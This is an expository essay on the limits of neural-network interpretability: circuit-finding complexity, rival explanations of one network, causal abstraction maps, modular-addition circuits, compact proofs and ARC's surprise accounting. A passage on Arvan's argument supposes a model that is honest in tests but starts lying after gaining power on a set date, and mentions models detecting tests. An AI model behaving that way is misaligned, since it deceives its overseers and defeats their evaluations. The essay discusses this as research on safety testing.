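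| Task | Removable parts | Parts kept using tests | Tested circuits that hold throughout the region | Parts kept using proofs | Time using proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering an aircraft on a runway | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

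The tests took less than a second on average, but most of the circuits they produced failed somewhere in the region. The circuits with proofs were only slightly larger, but making them reliable took much more computing time.

These networks are very small. The one for digits has 10,479 parameters. The largest, for traffic signs, has about 273,000, judging by its layers. A language model with 8 billion parameters has about 29,000 times as many as that.

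The regions are small as well. For the digits, each pixel value could change by at most 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues raised this limit to 0.05, the average circuit grew from 16 neurons to 29, which is nearly the whole network. In the runway network, doubling the permitted change from 0.005 to 0.01 left an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters in the circuit. If circuits keep growing as the regions do, a circuit with a guarantee for all inputs may be no simpler than the network itself.

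### Realistic inputs

These questions may be hard only because they cover inputs that never occur. For example, a set of pixels may fail to be a sufficient reason just because some pattern of static in the other pixels would change the output. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) study a less strict definition, which fixes the chosen input values, draws the others from a distribution such as the examples in a dataset, and requires only that the output stay the same with some probability, say 95%.

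Explaining a single output remains hard under this definition. For neural networks, it is NP-hard to find a set of values that satisfies the definition and contains no smaller set that also does, even when the distribution comes from a fixed dataset. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a set within any fixed factor of the smallest possible size, even if the dataset contains only one example.

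With one example, the task is to find which values to copy from the input into the example so that the network gives the same output as it does for the input. If the input and the example differ in 300 places, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible mixtures. Some may be unrealistic, since half of one photograph combined with half of another may look like nothing a camera would produce. The theorem allows such mixtures because it only requires each value to come from real data. A definition that allowed only realistic inputs might give a different result.

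A sufficient set of input positions is easier to find when it only has to preserve the output on average over a whole dataset. Bassan and colleagues prove that adding an input position to the set never lowers the average probability of keeping the same output. A search can therefore start with all the positions and drop them one at a time until any further removal would take the average below 95%. For an image of 784 pixels, this means computing the average at most about 308,000 times, and it works for any model that runs quickly. The resulting set usually determines the output on that dataset, but may not do so for a particular image.

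Bassan and colleagues also have a fast method for finding such a set, with a limit on how many times larger it can be than the smallest one. The limit depends on the model and the dataset, so the set may still be several times larger than necessary. The guarantee also assumes that the input values are independent of one another, which isn't true of neighbouring pixels in a photograph.

### From the worst case to trained networks

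Unless P = NP, an NP-hardness proof rules out a method that explains every network quickly, but it does not show that any particular network is hard to explain. The networks in these proofs are built by translating logical formulas or graphs, not by training, and a network trained to recognise traffic signs may have no similar structure.

Computers also routinely solve large instances of NP-complete problems, because practical instances often have structure that programs can exploit. For example, if a scheduling rule requires nurse A or nurse B to work and A is on leave, then B must work, which may settle several other rules. Adolfi and colleagues point out that finding a small sufficient circuit for one input is NP-complete, so one can efficiently translate the problem into SAT and use existing SAT solvers. For circuits that have to work on all inputs, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and theorists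 believe that it cannot be efficiently translated into SAT.

Whether trained networks have helpful structure is an empirical question. Adolfi and colleagues accept that they might, but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing methods often disagree with one another and find unfaithful circuits. These failures show that the existing methods are unreliable, but they are weak evidence that every fast method would be, particularly since the existing methods were not designed to find the smallest circuit.

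Hadad and colleagues provide some evidence on the other side. For the digit network, they computed a lower limit on the size of any circuit with their guarantees. This involved solving another NP-complete problem, but one that existing programs often solve quickly. In some runs, the circuit they had found by removing one neuron at a time matched this limit, so it was a smallest possible circuit. But with so few neurons, this is little evidence of how the difficulty grows with size.

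A proof that typical trained networks are hard to explain would need more than the theorems above provide. It would have to define "typical" by specifying a distribution over the networks that training produces from a given architecture and dataset with random starting weights, and another distribution over the questions people ask. It would then have to show that every fast method fails on a substantial share of these cases, whereas a worst-case proof needs only one failure for each method.

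P ≠ NP is probably too weak an assumption for proving that trained networks are hard to explain. As far as anyone knows, it could be true even if typical instances of every problem in NP were easy. Cryptographers face the same difficulty, because a cipher is useless if only a few of its keys are hard to guess. They therefore make stronger assumptions, for example that it is hard to factor the product of two large random primes. A proof about trained networks could start from an assumption like that, but it would still have to show that training on ordinary data puts problems of this kind into the weights.

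Even such a proof would not rule out a complete interpretation in the strict sense. Suppose a network scrambles its input the way websites scramble stored passwords, and outputs 1 only if the result equals a certain number. If the scrambling is secure, nobody can quickly find an input that gives 1. But a person who knows the scrambling method and the number can give a short description of the network that is correct for every input.

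## Why one network fits several explanations

Finding one circuit in a large network can take impractically long, but in a very small network a computer can check every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with networks that compute simple logical functions such as exclusive or. In nearly every network, they found many different explanations that passed the usual tests.

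Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if enough data would leave only one possible value for it. Two numbers are not identifiable from their sum, for example, because a sum of 10 could come from 3 and 7 or from 4 and 6. Méloux and colleagues call an explanation identifiable if no other explanation of the same behaviour meets the same standards.

### Eighty-five circuits for exclusive or

Méloux and colleagues trained one of their networks to compute exclusive or, using two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They then listed every possible circuit in the network and tested each one by removing everything else. They found 85 circuits that still gave all the right answers on the test data.

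They then tried to work out what the units in each circuit were doing. They accepted a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", as a unit's function if the unit's activations could be divided into zeros and ones that matched the gate's output for the unit's inputs. Each circuit had about 536 acceptable sets of gates on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The search left out explanations in which several units together compute one gate, so the true number is higher.

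Researchers sometimes start with an algorithm and look for a place in the network where it might run. Méloux and colleagues tried this with two formulas for exclusive or (XOR). Both fitted the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to its units.

Larger networks had more explanations. When hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for whole algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm match. The numbers fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, perhaps because it had fewer spare components, but they showed no clear further change beyond four gates.

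Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, with only three units each, contained 3,209 working circuits. If the earlier layers contain any working circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. But the part they could search was about as small as the first network, so this is weak evidence about networks that are large throughout. They accept that language models may be different, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

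Two explanations are called incompatible if they name different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different places. Incompatible explanations can both be true, so a network can have several complete interpretations. For example, the tent network described earlier has two short descriptions that are both right for every input between 0 and 1.

The tests also covered only zeros and ones, with a little random noise added. Two circuits that agree on these inputs may disagree on others, such as 3 and 2, so a wider test might tell them apart.

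### Swapping activations

*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when an algorithm's intermediate values correspond to something inside a network. The usual test is an *interchange intervention*. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its activations with those from a run on another input, and lets the forward pass continue. The researcher then makes the corresponding replacement in the algorithm and compares the two outputs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the fraction of interventions for which the outputs agree.

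The nine-number network from the first section is small enough to test completely on inputs of 0 and 1. Its output is h₁ − 2h₂. Suppose the algorithm is "or, but not and", where h₁ stands for "or" and h₂ for "and". An activation counts as 1 if it is positive, and the output counts as 1 if it is above ½.

On the input 1, 0, the activations are 1 and 0. If we replace h₁ with its value on the input 1, 1, which is 2, the output becomes 2 and counts as 1. In the algorithm, "or" is 1 for both inputs and "and" is still 0, so the answer is also 1. Here are all the combinations that swaps can produce:

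| h₁ | h₂ | Network's output | Counted as | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm passes every test, even for the three combinations that never occur without a swap (2 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 1).

Another algorithm, which counts the ones in the input and outputs 1 if the count is one, also passes. We can place the count in both hidden units together, so that each swap replaces both activations. The network then gives the output for the input that the new activations came from, just as the algorithm does when its count is swapped. The two algorithms are compatible, since the count is always "or" plus "and". However, "or, but not and" also correctly predicts what happens when only h₁ changes, while the counting algorithm makes no prediction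 about that.

Some algorithms fail to match the network. One such algorithm stores the first input and then compares it with the second. If we run it on 0, 0 and swap in the stored value from 1, 0, it compares 1 with 0 and outputs 1. With the stored value from 0, 1, it compares 0 with 0 and outputs 0. The network can't reproduce this difference, because h₁ and h₂ have the same values for 1, 0 as for 0, 1.

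### Maps that fit any algorithm

In larger networks, an intermediate value is often spread over many units, so there may be no single unit to swap. Researchers then use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers. They swap some of these numbers, then reverse the map to get activations again.

Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This restriction makes sense if the linear representation hypothesis is true and networks encode information linearly, for example as directions in activation space. But the theory of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, and there is evidence that networks encode some information in other ways.

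Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction the test excludes almost nothing. If the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that does the task, under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long. This is true of all finite texts.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
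- In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units for the algorithm's steps to fit in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

The second assumption is almost certainly true of a transformer with random starting weights and unlimited numerical precision. The third can fail in theory, but Sutter and colleagues think it usually holds in practice.

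The theorem is true because an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. Suppose a network computes exclusive or and has different activations for each of the four inputs. The algorithm that stores the first input, which failed above, will fit this network. The map can turn the activations for each input into two numbers, the value of the first input and a serial number for the input as a whole. Running the network on 0, 0 and swapping in the first number from 1, 0 then gives a combination that no actual input produces. The map can therefore translate this combination into any unused activations that lead to the output 1, which is the answer the algorithm requires. The same method works for every other swap. It fails for the nine-number network only because that network violates the second assumption.

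A map like this is built with complete knowledge of the network and the task, and Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting. To find out whether maps learned from limited data have the same problem, they trained maps of different sizes. One task was to decide whether two pairs of items match, meaning that the items are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, two algorithms for the task fitted the early layers of a small network much better than its third layer, which seemed to show where the network did each step. With more powerful maps, the algorithms fitted all the layers almost equally well. They even reached an accuracy above 80% in an untrained network with random weights.

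A third algorithm, which begins by copying the first item, never scored much above 50% with any map. Further experiments suggest the maps were too small for it. So even a powerful trained map may not fit an algorithm the theorem covers.

Sutter and colleagues also tested language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Their algorithm has one intermediate value, which records whether the giver is named first or second, and it answers with the other name. With a powerful map, the algorithm fitted every model perfectly before training, when the weights were random. It also largely fitted the two smallest models after training, although they never learned the task.

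A model with random weights has no method for choosing the right name, so the map must have supplied it. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names missing from the maps' training data, accuracy was low. The maps had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general property of the model. Testing on new names is therefore a useful check. Testing on an untrained copy of the network is also useful, because an explanation that fits random weights equally well can't be about what the network has learned.

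Sutter and colleagues call their problem a dilemma because restricting the maps is also risky. A linear map will miss anything the network encodes nonlinearly, and there is no agreed limit on how complex a map should be. For the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training along with the model's performance, which seems to favour linear maps. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this impression formally, and linear maps sometimes did better than the model.

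An older method, *probing*, has the same difficulty. A probe is a small program trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, give an extreme example. Developers sometimes connect a language model to an image-processing network and train the language model to write captions. We could call the language model a probe, but its English captions are not evidence that the image network represented English.

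One remedy is to count the map as part of the explanation's length. A short algorithm with an enormous map then counts as a long explanation, as does a short procedure that includes the whole weights file as "data". This exposes explanations that only seem short because part of their length was left out, but someone still has to decide how much extra length is worth a given gain in accuracy.

### Plus and quus

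The competing explanations so far have been about what happens inside a network. According to an older philosophical argument, even the function someone is computing can be in doubt.

In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke asked his readers to imagine a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. He defined a function called *quus*, where x quus y is x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. For 68 and 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5, but every sum the person has ever done fits both functions. Infinitely many other functions also fit, since we can change the 57 to 58, the 5 to 6, and so on. Kripke asked what fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus all along.

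Kripke rejected the obvious answer that the person would say 125 if asked, partly because people make mistakes and partly because some numbers are too large for anybody to add in a lifetime. What a person would say therefore isn't the same as the rule they mean to follow.

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, uses an argument of this kind against *alignment*, the project of making AI systems behave according to human values. He published it in the journal *AI & Society* and summarised it for readers of Scientific American in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan, 2025). Suppose a language model has told the truth in every test. It may have learned to tell humans the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then to lie. All the evidence from before that date fits both possibilities.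 The date has now passed, but a later one would work equally well.

Arvan argues that researchers can only ever test a tiny fraction of the situations a model might be in, and that for every well-behaved function that fits their evidence, infinitely many badly behaved ones fit it too. He concludes that no amount of research can reliably show which function a model has learned, and that safety tests can at best create an illusion of safety.

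### What fixed weights rule out

Once the weights are fixed, we can test rival functions against each other. If two functions differ on some context, running the network on that context shows that at least one of them is wrong. For example, we can enter 68 and 57 to find out whether a network computes plus or quus.

A weights file also contains no clock, so the network's function cannot give different answers to an identical context on different dates. A model can start lying on a certain date only if the context contains the date or some sign of it. Real systems often put the date in the prompt, and a model might also infer it from a news story or a file's timestamp.

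A tester in 2025 could therefore have given the model a prompt dated 2 January 2026, with false reports that the model now controlled the power grid. If a real situation later produced exactly the same context, the model's probabilities would be the same. Arvan points out that models can sometimes detect tests. But they can do this only if the test differs from real use in some token, and testers can reduce the differences, for example by copying contexts from real use.

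All of this is about one version of a model. If developers continue training it, the weights change and so may the function.

Arvan would probably answer that nobody can run a model on every context, and that a tester can't know which sign of the date or of the model's own power it might respond to. He would add that looking inside the model doesn't help. Anthropic has identified millions of concepts inside one of its Claude models, but Arvan denies that this maps the model's mind. He thinks a pattern of activations that seems to represent honesty might represent honesty only until a certain event.

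Random tests are evidence only about inputs from the source that was sampled, and a model that gains control of a power grid will receive inputs from a different source. Testing a pattern of activations on a sample of texts has the same weakness.

But the weights are evidence too, and we can use them to answer questions that tests leave open. We used the small network's nine weights and a few lines of algebra to prove that its output doesn't exceed 1 on any of infinitely many inputs. This finite evidence rules out every function that matches the network on the inputs tried so far but exceeds 1 on an untried one. Arvan's argument therefore can't prove that reliable interpretation is impossible for neural networks in general. Nobody has a proof like ours about honesty in large language models, and it isn't clear how to state the property formally. The obstacle there is that the analysis is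 difficult, and the existence of rival functions doesn't make it harder.

The number of rival explanations that fit a network doesn't make them probable. A pocket calculator's record of a million correct sums also fits endlessly many functions that get the next sum wrong, but we don't conclude that the calculator will probably get it wrong. To get a probability, we would need to know how likely training is to produce each function, and we can't learn that by counting the functions.

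Arvan recommends controlling AI systems the way societies control people, through police, the military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But his own argument also applies to this proposal, because all the evidence that a system responds to deterrence also fits a system that will later stop responding to it.

### Three questions that running the network leaves open

Even with fixed weights, we may not know how a model behaves in contexts where nobody has run it. This is the practical form of Arvan's problem. The model's behavior in each such context is definite, and a test or a proof could establish it.

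There may be no correct answer about what a network computes on inputs too long for it to receive. Suppose a network's context has room for two 400-digit numbers, and it adds all numbers up to that length correctly. We can describe its function as addition, or as one that adds numbers of up to 400 digits and returns 5 for anything longer. Running the network can't distinguish the two, because it never receives a 401-digit number. *Model Successor Functions* (2025) describes a similar gap in training, where a finite set of examples has a largest case but a rule such as addition applies to cases of any size.

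Both descriptions give the same output on every input this network can receive, so the choice between them makes no difference to predicting it. The choice matters only if someone lengthens the context. The new software and the weights then determine what the network does with 401 digits, which we can find out by running it. If the network adds column by column with a carry, there is some reason to expect it to keep adding correctly, based on its internal steps rather than its past answers.

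Kripke's objection about people's mistakes also applies to networks. If a network gets one sum in a thousand wrong, we can describe it as adding with occasional errors or as correctly computing a slightly different function. The second description is exact, but the first is shorter and may be more useful, as long as it mentions the errors.

The choice of concepts for the inside of a network is harder to settle. Davies and Khakzar use a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr developed for studying brains. Marr distinguished the goal of a system, the representations and algorithms it uses to reach it, and the physical parts that carry them out. For the nine-number network, "exclusive or" could be the goal and the nine numbers the parts. For the level in between, "or" and "and" are one choice of concepts and the count is another. Davies and Khakzar point out that without choosing concepts,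 we could only call the activations the representations and the forward pass the algorithm, which explains nothing.

Some researchers look inside language models for states from everyday psychology, such as beliefs, desires or intentions. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that matches between internal states and these concepts are too fragile to settle whether models have such psychological states, and that interpretation should start from behaviour instead. Starting from behaviour avoids depending on a particular alignment map, but we know a model's behaviour only from a limited number of runs, so the problem of untested contexts remains.

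An experiment can decide between two sets of concepts only if they predict different results for some swap of activations. Méloux and colleagues compare sets that make all the same predictions to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same measurements. They also discuss a practical view, that an explanation is good enough if it predicts a network's behaviour and lets people control it, even if it is not the only one.

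### Ranking the explanations

Scientists constantly have to choose between theories that fit the same data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, apply their criteria to neural networks. They were partly responding to a dispute in which two teams had proposed inconsistent mechanisms for the same small network. Their framework lists *explanatory virtues*, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They include:

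- Simplicity, which favours explanations with fewer parts or a shorter description.
- Unification, or scope, which favours explanations that connect many observations instead of treating each one separately.
- Fruitfulness, which is success on data that nobody had when they made the explanation.
- Being hard to vary, which means that no small change would improve the balance between accuracy and complexity.

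For the last of these, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give each explanation E a score:

log Acc(E) − k(E)

Acc(E) is the probability that E assigns to the observed data, and k(E) is a measure of E's complexity, such as Kolmogorov complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it raises the score.

For example, suppose that describing plus takes 50 bits and that quus takes another 30 for its exception at 57. Both give probability 1 to all the sums so far, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so plus scores −50 and quus scores −80. Deleting the exception from quus raises its score, so quus is easy to vary and ranks below plus. This ranking is a way of choosing what to believe before a decisive test, and the test can reverse it. If someone then enters 68 and 57 and gets 5, plus gives that result a probability of 0, so its score falls to minus infinity and quus ranks higher.

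The other virtues help compare the rival explanations in this section. Sutter and colleagues' powerful maps fitted random networks but failed on new names, so they lack fruitfulness. "Or, but not and" predicts the result of more swaps than the counting algorithm does, so it has wider scope. The counting algorithm may be simpler, since it has only one intermediate value.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also rate methods of explanation. They find that research on circuits is good at producing testable claims but usually studies one task at a time and has few general laws that predict which circuits a network will contain. The method that does best in their comparison turns an explanation into a proof that a network reaches a certain accuracy. A better explanation should give a stronger guarantee from a shorter proof. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

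All such rankings need an agreed measure of simplicity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi say interpretability researchers still lack. Counting the parts of each explanation can give a different ranking from counting its bits. For functions as short as these, the choice of programming language can also reverse the ranking. In a language that has quus built in, plus would need the longer description. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity alone is enough to choose between explanations, and question whether we should dismiss a completely different explanation because it involves one more unit. In their experiments, simplicity did not single out one explanation.

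The ranking also assumes that simpler explanations of a network are more likely to be true. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the hypothesis that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract. This is plausible where a short rule is the only way to handle a huge number of cases with limited weights. But training rewards good outputs on the training examples, and a network can get those right with a rule that fails elsewhere. For example, neural networks are bad at multiplying large numbers. If a network multiplied small numbers correctly but failed on large ones, the false explanation "it multiplies" would rank above any explanation that made an exception for large numbers.

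## What it takes to explain a very small network fully

Researchers who have put substantial effort into a network with only 432 weights do not think they understand it. The weights fit on one page and, written to three digits each, come to 1,296 digits, far fewer than the 70,000 digits of pi in the memorisation record. Another team has given a detailed account of a network about 500 times as large, so size is not the main obstacle. The results differ partly because the networks do different things and partly because the researchers set different standards for an explanation.

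### Adding on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113, meaning it gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. A clock adds modulo 12, so eight hours after six o'clock is two o'clock. Judging by the sizes of its layers, the transformer has about 227,000 parameters but only 12,769 possible inputs, the pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. After training on 30% of the pairs, it added nearly all the others correctly.

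"It adds modulo 113" is already a short and almost exact description of the network's answers, but Nanda and colleagues wanted to know how the network computes them.

The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and represents each by two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. It uses several circles with different spacings. On a circle with frequency k, the angle of the number a is wa, where w is k/113 of a full turn. To add a and b, the network adds their angles, using two identities from school trigonometry:

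cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is right and lower otherwise.

One circle leaves too little difference between right and wrong answers. With frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too large is 112/113 of a turn away from the right one, almost back at the same point, and scores 0.998. With frequency 35, the same wrong answer is nearly opposite the right one and scores −0.99. The network adds the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and this wrong answer about 1.4.

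Nanda and colleagues found this method in the weights as well as in the outputs. The weights that turn hidden activations into scores are a mixture of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with an error below 0.55%. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely follow a formula with a single frequency. The network did much worse when any one of the five frequencies was removed from the scores, but removing everything except the five cut its loss (a measure of how little probability it gives to the right answers) by 70%.

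The account also helped explain why the network got its training examples right early on but only began to get other sums right after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay known as *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues measured how well earlier versions of the network would have done with only the five frequencies. They found that the circle method developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the answers to new sums were still poor. Those answers then improved suddenly as the network lost what it had memorised.

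The account is approximate, however. The other 79 hidden units fit it less well, and the five cosines explain 95% of the variation in the scores. The formula gives the right answers but not the network's exact probabilities.

### Clocks and pizzas

Similar networks can do modular addition in another way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. In one network, they kept attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each token contributes, the same for every input. The trigonometric identities require multiplying coordinates, which a network can do with the help of attention that varies with the input. With attention fixed, the network learned to use the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle instead.

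A clock face shows why this works. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. The midpoint of 12 and 4 lies in the same direction, but nearer the centre. The midpoint of 8 and 8 is at 8, opposite 2. All three pairs add to 4 modulo 12, and all three midpoints are on the line through 2 and 8. Every other sum has its own line, so the network can find the sum by finding the nearest line. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm because the areas around the lines look like slices. They call the method that uses the identities the Clock algorithm.

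The Pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock face, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The formulas for the scores differ accordingly:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is 1 when the two numbers are equal and 0 when they are opposite on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula 75%. The network got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

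Zhong and colleagues also found the Clock algorithm in a network with ordinary attention, so their results do not refute the account by Nanda and colleagues. They show that an explanation of one network may be wrong about a similar network that gives the same answers. Many of their networks may use neither algorithm. Among one-layer transformers that got every new sum right, 34% passed a strict test of whether they arrange the numbers in circles, and among those with two to four layers, 6% to 12% did. Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of the others for later work.

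*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats Clock and Pizza as versions of one method, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 identify any whole number from 0 to 14. For example, only 7 leaves remainders of 1 and 2. Since 59 is prime, a network that adds modulo 59 cannot use exact remainders of this kind, but groups of units can approximate them. In one Pizza network, a unit with frequency 15 that responds strongly to a number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it, because 59/15 is about 3.9. Each group narrows down the answer, and together the groups identify it. This description covers both kinds of network, but it is less detailed than either formula and leaves out the trouble with opposite numbers.

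### A dispute about shuffles

There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as a single shuffle. Mathematicians call a system like this a group, and addition modulo 113 is another example. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the work on modular addition to networks that learn other groups. We can write a shuffle as a matrix, a small table of numbers, just as we can a rotation of the circle. Chughtai and colleagues argued that the networks turn the two shuffles they are given into matrices, multiply them and compare the product with the matrix for each possible answer.

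Stander and colleagues studied similar networks and argued instead that the units sort shuffles into classes, such as all the shuffles that move the top card to third place, and that the network combines information about many classes to find the answer. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later found structure that both accounts had missed and used it to partly reconcile them.

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by trying to prove from it that the networks were accurate. They could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. With their own, they proved high accuracy for nearly half of their networks, in less time than it would take to check every input. This is good evidence that the earlier explanations were incomplete. For the other networks, the proof may have failed because the explanation was wrong or because the proof was too crude.

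### Judging an explanation by the proof it gives

Gross and colleagues introduced this test, known as compact proofs, in 2024, using small transformers that find the largest of k numbers. Running such a network on every input always establishes its accuracy, but with four numbers from 0 to 63 this takes about 17 million runs, and each additional number multiplies the number of runs by 64.

Understanding the network can shorten the proof. Suppose the network's answer is right whenever its attention is higher on larger numbers than on smaller ones. Then the proof only has to cover the 2,016 pairs of different numbers from 0 to 63, however many numbers are in the input.

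Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tended to guarantee a lower accuracy. The guarantee was better when the explanation behind the proof was more faithful to the network. A vague or wrong explanation leads to either a long proof or a weak guarantee, so the test doesn't depend on whether anyone feels they understand the network.

The test can also be too harsh, because a proof has to allow for the small effects an explanation leaves out all adding up. Suppose the explanation puts the right answer ahead by 0.5 but leaves out ten effects that each change the lead by 0.1. If each effect is independently as likely to raise the lead as to lower it, they mostly cancel, and the network is right about 95% of the time. But a proof that uses only the size of the effects has to allow for all ten lowering the lead at once, by a total of 1.0, so it can't guarantee that the network gets even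 one answer right.

### Estimates without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, asks for an estimate instead of a proof. It treats an explanation of why a network performs well as a *mechanistic estimate*, which is an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from its structure. The estimate can be wrong, but it must not rely on the assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

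ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how knowing a program's structure can reduce the number of runs needed to estimate a probability. Suppose a program raises an alarm only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If we know from the program's structure that the conditions are independent, we can multiply their probabilities to get a 10⁻¹⁸ probability of an alarm. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million runs, while waiting for an alarm would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

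Conversely, suppose a simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for a function's average output, but the function outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Random sampling would give an estimate near 1. With 2ⁿ possible inputs, the mechanistic estimate rises only to 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the argument connects the tested inputs to the others. To raise it to 1, someone has to find a reason why the function outputs 1 on every input.

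ARC conjectures that for any type of network, some mechanistic method can always estimate at least as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of computation, if it is given suitable advice about the network's structure. The advice can't just be the answer, because the method has to handle questions drawn at random from a large family. But it may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. ARC is seeking an explanation that an algorithm can use, even if a person can't understand it, so an estimate could pass this test without providing a complete interpretation in the strict sense.

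ARC also has a test for full understanding, called *surprise accounting*. An event with probability p counts as −log₂ p bits of surprise. The total for an explanation includes the surprise of any facts it finds about the weights that could have been otherwise, plus any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy given the explanation. ARC compares this total with the amount of selection that produced the network. For example, trying 1,024 random networks and keeping the best one applies 10 bits of selection. If the total surprise is no greater than the selection, ARC considers the network fully understood.

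### Ten weights

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers that do simple tasks and have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The task ARC has studied longest is finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The networks for this task are recurrent. They read one number at a time, updating their hidden units each time, and score each position after the last number.

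The smallest one ARC describes has two hidden units and reads two numbers, x and y, so it only has to find the smaller. It has ten weights: two for the input, four between the hidden units and four for the output. ARC also built a tidy version by hand, with every weight equal to 1 or −1. After reading x, its hidden units are

p = max(x, 0)

q = max(−x, 0)

and after reading y they are

r = max(−p + q + y, 0)

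s = max(p − q − y, 0)

The score is r − s for the first position and s − r for the second. Since p − q always equals x, r is max(y − x, 0) and s is max(x − y, 0), so r − s equals y − x. The first position therefore gets the higher score exactly when x is the smaller number. For example, if x is 0.3 and y is −0.5, then r is 0 and s is 0.8. The scores are −0.8 and 0.8, so the network correctly picks the second position.

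The trained network has less tidy weights and is wrong about once in 13,000 pairs. The second score minus the first is a₀x − a₁y, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on which of six linear regions the pair is in. In four regions, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to prove that the network is always right. In the other two, which contain the line x = y, a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2,048.

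The network thus switches its answer along a line slightly tilted from x = y, and it is wrong in the two thin wedges between the lines. Each wedge spans 1/4,096 of a radian, so together they span 1/2,048. The test numbers come from a bell curve that makes every direction equally likely, so the error rate is the wedges' share of a full circle, which is 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000. ARC found this rate with a handful of calculations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs.

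Here is the surprise accounting for this explanation:

| What ARC checked | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between hidden units is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in four regions | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ agree to one part in 2,048 in two regions | 22 |
| What remains surprising about the accuracy | about 0 |
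| Total | about 40 |

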